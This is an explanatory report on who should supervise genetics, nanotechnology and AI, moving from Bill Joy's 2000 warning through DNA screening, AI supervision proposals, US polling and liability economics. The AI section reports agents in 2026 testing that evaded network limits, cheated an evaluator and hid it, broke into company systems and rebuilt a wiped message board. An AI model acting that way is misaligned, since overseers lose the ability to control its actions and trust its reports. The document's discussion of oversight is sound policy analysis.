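# Who should supervise genetic, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) technologies

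## What the GNR technologies are and why Bill Joy wanted them controlled

In April 2000, the American computer scientist Bill Joy grouped together genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), arguing that each could do catastrophic harm and that private companies were doing nearly all the work on them. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. He had also co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, and his warning caused a stir (Karin, 2000).

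In the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that his unease began in the autumn of 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil predict that people would become robots or fuse with them. Joy had regarded thinking robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil's record as an inventor made him reconsider. After more reading, he concluded that humanity was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes".

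### The three technologies

Joy used "genetics" to mean genetic engineering, which changes the DNA of a living thing so that its cells follow the altered design and copy it when they divide. He expected it to bring better crops and cures for many diseases, but he feared that an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory might start an engineered epidemic. He called this a White Plague, after a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by his family's murder, makes a contagious disease that kills selectively.

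Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Joy drew his understanding of it from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", tiny machines that would build products molecule by molecule. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. In Drexler's example, a replicator copies itself once every thousand seconds. After ten hours, it would have doubled 36 times, producing about 69 billion machines (2^36). They would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two, although Drexler added that they would run out of raw material long before then. Joy thought a single laboratory accident might be enough to start "gray goo", the nickname for replicators that escape and consume the living world.

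Joy used "robotics" to mean intelligent machines, including what people now call artificial intelligence (AI). He expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought might be enough for a machine of human-level intelligence. He saw only a small step from there to a machine that makes improved copies of itself. His account of how people might lose control of such machines came from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw merit in one passage, which describes people losing control without meaning to give it up and without machines seizing it. They hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until society depends on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide.

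### Joy's argument

The three fields have self-replication in common. Joy wrote that a bomb explodes only once, whereas a robot, an engineered organism or a nanomachine might multiply. Runaway copying was a familiar fault in the computer networks he had worked on for 25 years, but at worst it disabled a machine or brought down a network. In the GNR fields, it would cause physical damage.

Joy then compared what a person would need to cause such damage with what the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the 20th century had required. To build an atomic bomb, a state needed closely guarded information and raw materials that hardly anyone could get. Biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale operations. Joy argued that GNR would require no rare materials or large plants, only knowledge, which is free to copy. Individuals and small groups could therefore gain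 destructive power that only governments had possessed. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", by analogy with weapons of mass destruction.

Finally, Joy observed that companies were developing GNR "almost exclusively", under competitive pressure and with great financial rewards in view. Governments had developed the 20th-century weapons, largely for military use and in their own laboratories, whereas GNR had obvious commercial uses. A government can close its own laboratory or keep the results secret, but it has no such control over a firm that sells seeds, drugs or software. GNR is also harder to monitor than nuclear technology. In 1945 the civilian and military uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separable, and instruments could easily measure the radioactivity from a bomb test. The same equipment may produce an engineered microbe for a medicine or one for a weapon.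 Joy added that companies had little reason to publicise the dangers, because there was no profit in it.

Some of these steps could be wrong without undermining the others. Self-replication matters most for the risk of accidents, while the spread of knowledge matters most for deliberate misuse. The point about companies would still hold if Joy were wrong about both. His evidence for the size of the risk was weak because it consisted of personal judgements. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving.

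### What he asked for

Joy first considered technical defences and rejected them. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines, but Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself. He thought the only realistic course was relinquishment, by which he meant choosing not to develop technologies that are too dangerous, or not to pursue the knowledge behind them. His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, on the reasoning that they take enormous effort to create but terrorists and rogue states could then easily duplicate them. Joy wanted compliance verified on an unprecedented scale, online and at physical sites, with new protection for intellectual property so that companies could tolerate the scrutiny. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath,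 and to blow the whistle when necessary, "even at high personal cost". Critics have called relinquishment unenforceable, and Joy later added a proposal about insurance.

Joy did not say who should do the verifying. He came closest in a footnote on an argument by David Forrest, who had written about regulating nanotechnology. Forrest argued that making developers liable for the damage they cause could not replace regulation, because no developer could cover the cost of a destroyed biosphere. That leaves government regulation, which Joy called "not a comforting thought".

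### Where the technologies stand in 2026

Of the three technologies, genetics has come closest to the everyday commerce that Joy foresaw. A laboratory that wants a gene can send the sequence to a supplier and receive the DNA. Genewiz, one such supplier, offers finished genes in eight business days, or as few as five for rush orders, according to its *Gene Synthesis* page. Twist Bioscience, another supplier, shipped products to about 4,100 customers in its 2026 financial year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Twist Bioscience (TWST) Stock Price, News & Analysis*. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes the technology as fundamental to American biotechnology but warns that someone could misuse it, deliberately or by accident, and cause harm.

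Yet knowledge alone is not quite enough here, because most people who want a dangerous DNA sequence must still get someone to make it, and that someone can refuse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, found that centralised suppliers made nearly all synthetic DNA and screened both customers and orders, but warned that this might not last (NTI, 2023). New "benchtop" machines let a laboratory print its own DNA without placing an order. If they spread without safeguards, this check will disappear and Joy's description will become more accurate than it was when he wrote it.

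The checkpoint also has gaps. Screening began as a voluntary industry practice, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces its move into executive and legislative action in Washington. The newest American policy covers only scientists who work with federal money, as the title of NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* indicates, and covering the rest would take an act of Congress.

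In nanotechnology, Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely" within 20 years, but it had not happened by 2020. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in 2001 that self-replicating nanorobots were impossible because their fingers would be too fat to fit around the atoms they had to place and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler and his colleagues answered that the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins, already assembles molecules precisely without either problem. The two men never agreed. In 2004, however, Britain's Royal Society judged self-replicating machines too distant to concern regulators, and Drexler and a co-author argued that nanoscale manufacturing did not need them. The word "nanotechnology" now mostly refers to engineered materials, such as carbon nanotubes, which raise the kinds of questions about toxicity and pollution that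 chemicals regulators already handle. Gray goo remains a hypothesis, so a supervisor would have no self-replicating machines to inspect.

The "robotics" part of GNR is now mainly a question about AI, especially frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. Events here have moved towards Joy's fears. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use AI to build AI, which resembles the machine that improves its own copies. It also reports that between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got around network restrictions during internal training and security tests at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The agents cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in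 May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board that the agents had been using to communicate, but they built another within days of testing resuming. The agents were not reproducing themselves, and OpenAI did stop the incident, but for weeks the company had lost track of what its own systems were doing.

Joy expected technologies that needed no large facilities, but a frontier AI model needs some of the largest in existence. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate from the news site The Information that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Very few organisations can spend that much, so a supervisor would know whom to watch. This advantage lasts only while the trained model stays with its developer, because anyone who obtains the model, which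 is a computer file, can copy it.

In the same 2026 paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a drift like the one in Kaczynski's passage, but more soberly and in the context of management and law. They argue that organisations give control away, rather than AI taking it from people, and that they do so one delegation at a time until no one is in a position to say no. Their remedy is to decide in advance which named person can stop a system.

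### What supervision consists of

Supervising a technology means setting rules for it, checking that they are kept, and being able to stop or punish those who break them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power, lists these as separate jobs. According to the NRC's *How We Regulate*, the agency writes regulations, licenses applicants before they may operate a plant or use nuclear material, inspects what licensees do, and imposes sanctions on violators. It also studies accidents across the industry for faults that more than one plant may share, and has a procedure for responding to reports of wrongdoing.

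*The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* (2025) makes a similar division for AI. It sorts a regulator's tools into registration and disclosure, monitoring, and enforcement, and compares them to the licences, inspections and enforcement actions of the US Food and Drug Administration. The scheme gives little guidance on what an official should do when something looks dangerous but no rule yet forbids it. Wills focuses on that problem in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. His model is the bank supervisor, who can read internal documents, interview employees at all levels and use judgement about whether to act. Under his proposal, the law would forbid a company to train a model above a certain amount of computing power unless it submitted to supervision. Officials would begin with advice. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to the system or, in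 an extreme case, revoke the licence.

Supervision of frontier AI today most clearly lacks the power to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that different groups hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and that no structure connects them. Companies build the systems and decide when to release them. Independent evaluators can examine the systems and issue warnings. Governments can regulate only within their own borders, while the race to build AI is global.

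Several candidates could take on some or all of these jobs. The companies could supervise themselves, perhaps with insurers setting conditions. Scientists could do the checking, along with outside evaluators (independent organisations that test a developer's models or inspect its safety work). Governments could extend the remit of existing agencies or create a new regulator with the power to halt a project. An international body could try to set binding rules for countries that would otherwise race one another. One body need not do everything, since the expertise to test a model and interpret the results may belong to a different organisation from the legal authority to withdraw it.

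All of these measures would depend on people inside the companies. Inspectors see only what is there on the day they visit, and companies choose what to put in their written reports. OpenAI's engineers had some of the warning signs in May 2026, two months before the audit explained them. Joy acknowledged this dependence when he asked engineers to speak up "even at high personal cost", but he left them to bear the consequences.

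## What the public wants and whom it would trust to supervise

Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI, and polls since 2025 have found similar results with several wordings of the question. Results vary much more on who should supervise AI, partly because people are undecided and partly because each pollster offered a different list of supervisors. Older polls on nanotechnology and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms, or the redesign of existing ones) show how much a question's wording can change the result.

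### Support for regulating AI

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked adults the simplest question, whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In February and March 2026, 65 percent of 1,330 respondents chose "too little". In June and July, 68 percent of 1,320 did, and only 8 percent chose "too much". The centre interviewed 1,241 people both times, which let it track individual changes of mind, and the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose by 12 points, so the centre could evidently detect changes of opinion, but it found hardly any on regulation.

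Other polls, with different wording, found similar or greater support. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found that 66 percent wanted more regulation in October 2026, up six points since December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), from the University of Southern California (USC), reports that 76 percent of 2,980 adults surveyed that same month thought the government was doing too little. According to TechRadar, 74 percent in Quinnipiac University's spring poll wanted the government to do more. Familiarity with AI made little difference in the USC survey, where 73 percent of daily users also thought the government was doing too little.

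Party also makes less difference than it does on most American issues. In Annenberg's summer round, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans chose "too little". The spring figures for independents deserve little weight. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) put the share at 72 percent, but the centre's later report gives 61 percent for the same survey. The two documents may sort people by party differently, and the later one counts only 162 independents.

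None of these questions mentions a trade-off. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked whether AI developers should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 percent were in favor and 9 percent were opposed. The poll came out after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have increased support. But general views of AI had changed little since March, with 53 percent expecting it to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The word "independent" also doesn't specify who would write or enforce the standards.

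Two other autumn figures are harder to interpret. MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports a survey for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies (the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll) in which 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Some of that support may be due to the word "bipartisan", since few people would ask for a partisan agency. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), but a person can think that without wanting the government to step in.

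Polls by advocacy groups show the most lopsided results, partly because of the alternatives they offer respondents. In *New Polling*, from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, 81 percent of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred regulatory guardrails and 6 percent preferred no regulation. The poll offered no option in between. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is more informative because it tested mandatory safety and security standards against several alternatives, and voters preferred the standards to each one. Demand Progress (2025), another campaigning organisation, asked Democrats about a bill for preemption, a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject, after telling them that its main proposers were Donald Trump and some Republicans. Their answers therefore partly reflect their views of Trump.

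### Four questions about who should supervise

Four surveys asked Americans to choose between supervisors or to rate them. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) each reported a Fox News poll of registered voters, and the same two firms conducted both polls. Annenberg asked its question in the spring of 2026 and Navigator in the autumn.

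| Survey | Question | Answers allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balara, December 2025 (1,001 voters) | Who should oversee AI | One | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, president 11%, nobody about 10% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 (1,330 adults) | Whether the federal government or the states should take the lead | One of two | Federal government 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
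| Balara, May 2026 (1,002 voters) | How much responsibility each body should have | A rating for each | "A great deal": tech industry 54%, federal government 51%, states 39% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Whom people most trust to regulate AI | Three | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organisation 21%, none of those listed 17% |

In the December poll the tech industry came first, although its lead was within the margin of error. It was the only reported answer outside government. Most voters wanted government to supervise, but they were split among the states, Congress and the president, which together had 61 percent, more than twice the industry's share.

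The number of picks each voter gets matters as much as the list of options. In a hypothetical vote, 100 people choose among companies and three government bodies. Forty put companies first. The other 60 divide their first choices evenly among the government bodies and prefer any of the three to companies. If each voter has one pick, companies win with 40 votes to 20 for each government body. If each voter has three picks, the 60 name all three government bodies, and the 40 name companies plus two government bodies. If the 40 spread those extra picks evenly, each government body gets about 87 votes and companies still get 40, so companies fall from first to last even though no voter's preferences have changed.

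For this reason, Navigator's 48 percent for independent experts cannot be compared with Fox's 28 percent for the industry. Navigator's figure counts everyone who named experts among up to three choices, and experts may have been the first choice of all of these people or of very few. The two sets of percentages also have different totals. In Navigator's, the 83 percent of respondents who trusted somebody could each make up to three choices, so the percentages could add up to as much as 249. The four bodies in the table account for 123.

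The two polls still allow one comparison. Companies did worse in Navigator's poll, where respondents had three picks, than in Fox's, where they had one. Extra picks can only add to a body's share if the list stays the same, so something else must have lowered the companies' share. The most likely cause is the list, because Navigator offered independent experts "outside the government and artificial intelligence industry" and a new agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), neither of which was among the answers Fox reported. A voter who picked the industry in Fox's December poll because it understands the technology may have preferred experts who understand it and do not sell it. Fox also asked who should oversee AI, while Navigator asked whom people trusted to regulate it, and the polls were ten months apart.

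Fox changed its question in May 2026, and the industry's figure rose from 28 to 54 percent. The rise did not reflect greater confidence in the industry, because voters now rated each body separately and could give a great deal of responsibility to several at once. "Responsibility" is also ambiguous. A voter may think that a company bears great responsibility for its product because somebody else should hold it to account.

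The states' ranking also depends on which options a poll offers. They came slightly ahead of Congress in the December poll, but trailed the federal government by 15 percent to 52 in Annenberg's survey, which offered it as a single option. Combining Congress and the president in the December poll also puts the federal level ahead of the states, by 35 percent to 26. A third of Annenberg's respondents were not sure, which is probably a better measure of how firmly people hold views on the question.

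A fifth survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. The firm polled 2,000 adults in September and October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. International scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations took the top three places, with technology companies fourth. The survey also tested respondents' knowledge of what AI systems can already do. The highest scorers, 24 percent of the sample, put international scientific organisations first, while the lowest scorers, 15 percent, put technology companies first.

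Low scorers on the test were more open to a role for the companies, but this does not show that people turn against company control as they learn more. Frequent users, tech workers and people who rated their own knowledge as advanced were also more open to such a role. The test also gave credit for recognising that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, and people already worried about AI would tend to get those items right.

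Support for an international supervisor is just as sensitive to wording. An international scientific organisation did very well in Bryson Gillette's survey, but only 21 percent of respondents picked an international organisation, "such as one run by the United Nations", as one of their three choices in Navigator's. The involvement of scientists seems to account for much of the first organisation's appeal. When Fox asked in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently, voters split 51 to 49. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans opposed it.

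### Older polls on nanotechnology and synthetic biology

Soon after Joy's article appeared, the sociologist William Bainbridge asked about its central claim in a web survey that the National Geographic Society and the National Science Foundation sponsored. Only 9 percent of respondents agreed that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species, while 57 percent agreed that people would benefit greatly from nanotechnology. Bainbridge took this to mean that Joy had little public support.

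In September 2026, by contrast, Quinnipiac found 73 percent very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Opinion has probably moved, but the difference between these two numbers does not measure how far. Agreeing that a threat exists is a stronger position than being somewhat concerned about a possible one, and people who fill in a National Geographic web survey are likely to be more favourable to science than average. Prompting also matters, because many people will say that a danger worries them once a pollster names it, even if they would not have thought of it themselves. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, describes a survey by the Existential Risk Observatory that asked people to name, in their own words, the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7 percent of Americans and 11 percent of Dutch respondents mentioned AI.

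In a survey of 1,850 Americans summarised by Econlib (2007), 81 percent had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. After reading a two-sentence definition, 89 percent had an opinion, with 53 percent expecting the benefits to outweigh the risks and 36 percent expecting the reverse. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who worked on the survey, told the Nanotechnology Project that people reacted instinctively and then, as they learned more, divided along cultural and political lines. If so, teaching people about a technology may not lead them to agree on how to supervise it.

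Jane Macoubrie, a communication researcher, addressed the public's ignorance of nanotechnology by briefing people before asking what they thought. *Informed Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology and Trust in Government* (Macoubrie, 2005) describes her study of 177 people in 12 groups in Spokane, Dallas and Cleveland. Each group read balanced material on nanotechnology and the agencies that might regulate it, wrote down hopes and concerns, and then discussed them. At the end, 55 percent felt that "government control beyond voluntary standards is necessary", 11 percent thought voluntary standards would be adequate, and 33 percent were not sure.

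Macoubrie's participants were not a national sample, so the 55 percent figure applies only to them. The study is more useful for the reasons they gave. They cited asbestos, nuclear power and the painkiller Vioxx, whose serious harms came to light after they were in use. Their first request of government was more safety testing before products go on sale, and their second was more product information. Half still felt positive about the technology by the end, so distrust of an industry's promises may not stop people from wanting its products.

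Hart Research Associates, a polling firm, conducted a series of national polls on synthetic biology for the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington. Support for federal regulation was two-thirds in 2009, 52 percent in 2010 and 45 percent in 2013. Hart changed the question between the 2009 and 2010 polls, so the drop between those years is not evidence of a trend.

In a survey of 1,001 adults for Hart Research Associates' *Nanotechnology, Synthetic Biology, & Public Opinion* (2009), 66 percent agreed that the federal government should regulate research on creating synthetic life, and 21 percent disagreed. Interviewers had first told them that the creation of synthetic life might be very close and that researchers expected to make an artificial organism within months, which gave people a reason to see the matter as urgent. They read out the statement about regulation as one of several, without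 pairing it with an alternative.

From 2010, Hart Research Associates asked people whether voluntary guidelines, written jointly by industry and government, could provide adequate oversight of synthetic biology, or whether they could not and the federal government should therefore regulate it. Live Science's *One-Third of Americans Back Ban on Synthetic Biology* reported that just over half of 1,000 people chose regulation in 2010 and 36 percent chose guidelines. In Hart's *Awareness & Impressions Of Synthetic Biology* (2013), 45 percent of 804 adults chose regulation and 43 percent chose guidelines.

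These two results are comparable. For simple random samples of that size, the margin of error on the difference between two polls is about 4.6 points, so the seven-point fall is probably real, although it could be as small as two or three points. The series supports only a modest shift towards voluntary guidelines over three years. It also suggests that support for regulation depends heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's poll compared regulation with nothing and got 81 to 6, while Hart compared it with a plausible compromise and got a near tie.

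Hart's respondents also judged synthetic biology by its use. In 2013, 51 percent would have supported releasing engineered mosquitoes in their own neighbourhood to fight disease, but 61 percent saw food additives made by engineered bacteria as a negative development. A supervisor could try to prevent biological weapons, the main concern of 28 percent, but inspection would not resolve the objection of the 27 percent who thought it morally wrong to create artificial life.

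Partisan politics has affected more recent polling on biotechnology. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2026) asked 1,060 likely voters in May how familiar they were with "gain of function" research, which can make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Fifteen percent were very familiar with it and 29 percent not at all. The next question defined the term and asked whether Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist, had told the truth about federal funding for such work. The answers reflect opinions of Fauci more than views on how laboratories should be supervised.

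### How many people would rather stop

Joy wanted to relinquish some technologies rather than supervise them, and a sizeable minority of the public leans toward his view. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked people to choose among four statements about the pace of AI development. Thirty percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose slowing down. A year earlier, Bryson Gillette had found far more support for stopping, with just under two-thirds backing an immediate pause until developers had proved their systems safe.

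The gap comes at least partly from how the polls asked their questions. Bryson Gillette's respondents rated each approach separately and could support as many as they liked, even when the approaches conflicted. Among those who worked in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. Quinnipiac's 30 percent is the better estimate of how many people would choose a halt over milder measures.

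In 2013, Hart asked people to choose between banning synthetic biology research until its implications were better understood and letting it go ahead. A similar share, 34 percent, chose the ban, and 61 percent wanted research to go ahead. Only 8 percent of Macoubrie's briefed participants wanted to ban new nanotechnology products, but the main alternative on their questionnaire was that a ban would be "overreacting", which may have put people off choosing one. Most of this support is for a temporary halt. The closest result to Joy's own position comes from Bryson Gillette's survey, in which 30 percent thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

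### Wanting regulation and doubting the regulator

The public wants more regulation but has little faith in the government that would have to provide it. Fox News (2026) polled 1,005 registered voters in January 2026 and found that 63 percent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same as in its polls since 2023. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 2,064 adults surveyed in May thought government policy would certainly or probably not ensure that people used AI appropriately. Opinion was more evenly split in the Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, where 44 percent had a lot of or some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent had little or none.

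These doubters and the supporters of regulation are to a large extent the same people. If 66 percent want more regulation and 63 percent lack confidence in the regulator, at least 29 percent must do both, and the true overlap is probably much larger. (The two figures come from different polls, so this is only a rough floor.)

An opponent of regulation could read this as a warning that the public would not welcome what it asks for. Hart's 2013 survey provides some evidence for that view, since distrust of the government seems to reduce support for regulation somewhat. Among people with confidence in the federal government's handling of new technology, 59 percent wanted it to regulate synthetic biology. Among those with little confidence, only 38 percent did, and 49 percent preferred voluntary guidelines.

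But distrust of the companies is at least as strong. Seventy-four percent told Quinnipiac that they had not much trust, or none at all, in the leaders of AI companies. In the USC survey, 71 percent did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest on the development of data centres, and 59 percent said the same of the national government. Much of the doubt about government is also a prediction of how it will perform. CBS asked what policy would achieve rather than what it should attempt, and people who think the government has done too little so far have good reason to expect little from it next year.

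People also trust some parts of government more than others, a difference that can't be measured by asking only about "the federal government". After their briefing, half of Macoubrie's participants trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to manage the risks of nanotechnology. Forty-six percent trusted the Environmental Protection Agency and 43 percent the FDA, but only 31 percent trusted the White House and 27 percent Congress. In the group discussions, many thought ordinary agency staff were honest and hardworking but their superiors were open to political pressure. Two decades later, a poll listed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in March 2026 similarly found that Americans increasingly trusted career scientists at the CDC, the FDA and the National Institutes of Health, but not the agencies' leaders.

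How a poll describes government can even change whether people trust it more than business. In 2009 Hart asked about named agencies, such as the FDA, and the public had more confidence in them than in businesses to manage the risks of new technology. In 2013 it asked about "the federal government", which came last with 33 percent, behind businesses at 50 percent and university scientists at 69 percent. Fox's December 2025 poll offered voters Congress and the president as options, the two parts of government that Macoubrie's participants had trusted least, so a technical agency might have done better.

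Scientists do well in almost every poll that includes them. Research!America (2026), which lobbies for research funding, found in January 2026 that 83 percent of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in scientists. But people who trust scientists may not have considered them as regulators, and Navigator did not ask who would appoint the experts or what powers they would have.

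Trust also depends on who is in office. In Fox's January poll, 57 percent of supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement were confident that the federal government could regulate AI, compared with 36 percent of all voters. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap was the smallest of any issue the centre tested. Democrats and Republicans agree that AI needs more rules, but their agreement may not survive a dispute over which politicians will write them. This is a practical reason to give a supervisor some independence from elected officials.

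### Knowledge and priorities

Legislators might reasonably discount public opinion on subjects that people know little about, especially nanotechnology and synthetic biology. In Hart's 2009 survey, 31 percent had no view on whether the benefits of synthetic biology would outweigh its risks. After respondents heard a few sentences about both, that share fell to 6 percent, while the share expecting the risks to outweigh the benefits rose from 19 to 35 percent. Opinions formed during an interview depend heavily on what the interviewer has just read out.

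The objection is weaker for AI, which people encounter in daily life. In the summer of 2026, 76 percent of Annenberg's respondents had heard at least a moderate amount about it, and 79 percent had used it in the past month. Their views were also somewhat stable. When the same people were asked in spring and again in summer what they expected AI to do to the country, the correlation between their answers was 0.64, where 1 means perfectly consistent answers and 0 means no relation. Still, many people did change their answers.

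The surveys are stronger evidence that the public supports compulsory, independent checks than that it supports any particular institution to run them. Most people can judge without technical training that a company should not supervise itself. They have had much less occasion to consider whether an FDA-style agency would work better than a committee of experts, but they will still choose one if a pollster asks.

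The demand is also widespread, but it is not a top priority for most voters. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81 percent of voters thought it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. The question combines two subjects, so someone who cares only about jobs would still say yes. It also doesn't ask voters to weigh AI against other issues. When Navigator asked people to choose their top five issues for the president and Congress, 21 percent included AI, compared with 61 percent for inflation and the cost of living, 44 percent for jobs and the economy, and 41 percent for healthcare.

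That 21 percent was three times the December 2025 figure and put AI level with crime and taxes, so pressure on politicians is growing quickly from a low base. For now, a legislator who votes against AI regulation will disappoint most voters but lose few votes over it. The companies that would be regulated care much more about the outcome and have the money to influence it.

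## The argument against leaving corporations unchecked

The argument for supervising companies has four premises. A company does not bear the full cost of a catastrophe it causes. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. The company learns of a danger before anyone else and gains nothing by publishing it. The people exposed to the danger never agreed to it. If all this is true, somebody outside the company must be able to stop it. All four premises have critics, and the events of 2026 support some better than others.

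### Who pays for a catastrophe

In Wired's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), the interviewer remarked that markets were still pouring money into genomics, nanotechnology and robotics. "Because they don't have to pay the bill," Joy replied. Economists call such a bill an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who caused it. Courts can shift some of this cost back to a company by ordering it to pay damages, but they cannot collect more than the company has.

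In an invented example, a company worth $10 billion runs a project that has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is $100 million a year, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year. A safety measure that halved the risk would be worth up to $50 million a year to society but only $500,000 to the company. If the measure cost $5 million a year, a company that looked only at its own accounts would not buy it, even if the law made it liable for all the harm and the courts worked perfectly.

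Legal scholars call this the "judgment-proof" problem, because a court's judgment cannot reach money that the defendant does not have. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) traces the analysis to Summers (1983), Landes and Posner (1984) and Shavell (1986). *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets and plans for a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build a plant that nobody should build, and then spend too little on running it safely. In Shavell's model, companies with very few assets take no care, and above that level care increases with assets.

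Shavell found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, which holds a company liable only if it failed to take proper care. If the law counted the safety measure in the invented example as proper care, buying it would remove all $1 million of the company's expected liability instead of half. The company would then pay up to $1 million for it, twice as much as before but still a fiftieth of its value to society. A negligence rule also requires a court to decide what proper care is, which is hard when the technology is new.

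Whether today's AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tested them against a liability of $20 billion, chosen because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, since their main assets are software and staff, and staff can leave. OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed investors willing to put in more money after a disaster. Trout's figures date from 2025, when Anthropic was valued at about $60 billion. The company has since signed computing agreements for far larger sums, so it could probably now survive a $20 billion judgment. But the worst disasters could cost far more than that, and no developer could pay for the engineered epidemic that Joy feared.

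Companies often reply that the law and their own reputations already keep them careful. *Nano-protecting the public* is a 2008 debate on this point for nanotechnology. George Kimbrell, a lawyer at the International Center for Technology Assessment, cited cigarettes and asbestos as products that companies had knowingly made unsafe. Aatish Salvi, vice president of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, answered that the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Clean Air Act and other laws already punished any manufacturer that caused harm. Salvi had a point that new rules could duplicate existing ones, but the laws he listed are government supervision. His argument opposes extra rules for nanotechnology but doesn't support leaving its makers unchecked.

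Reputation restrains companies best when the victims are customers, because people stop buying a product that hurts them. Trout therefore found much less reason to intervene over ordinary product accidents than over catastrophes that harm people who aren't customers. The company at fault would also not bear all of the damage to reputation, because after an AI disaster on the scale of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the public would probably distrust every developer, including the careful ones.

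### What competition does to caution

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two companies would both prefer that both slow down rather than both race. Each still does better by racing, because it takes the lead if its rival slows down and avoids falling behind if its rival races. Both therefore race. A rule that binds both companies would give them the outcome they prefer.

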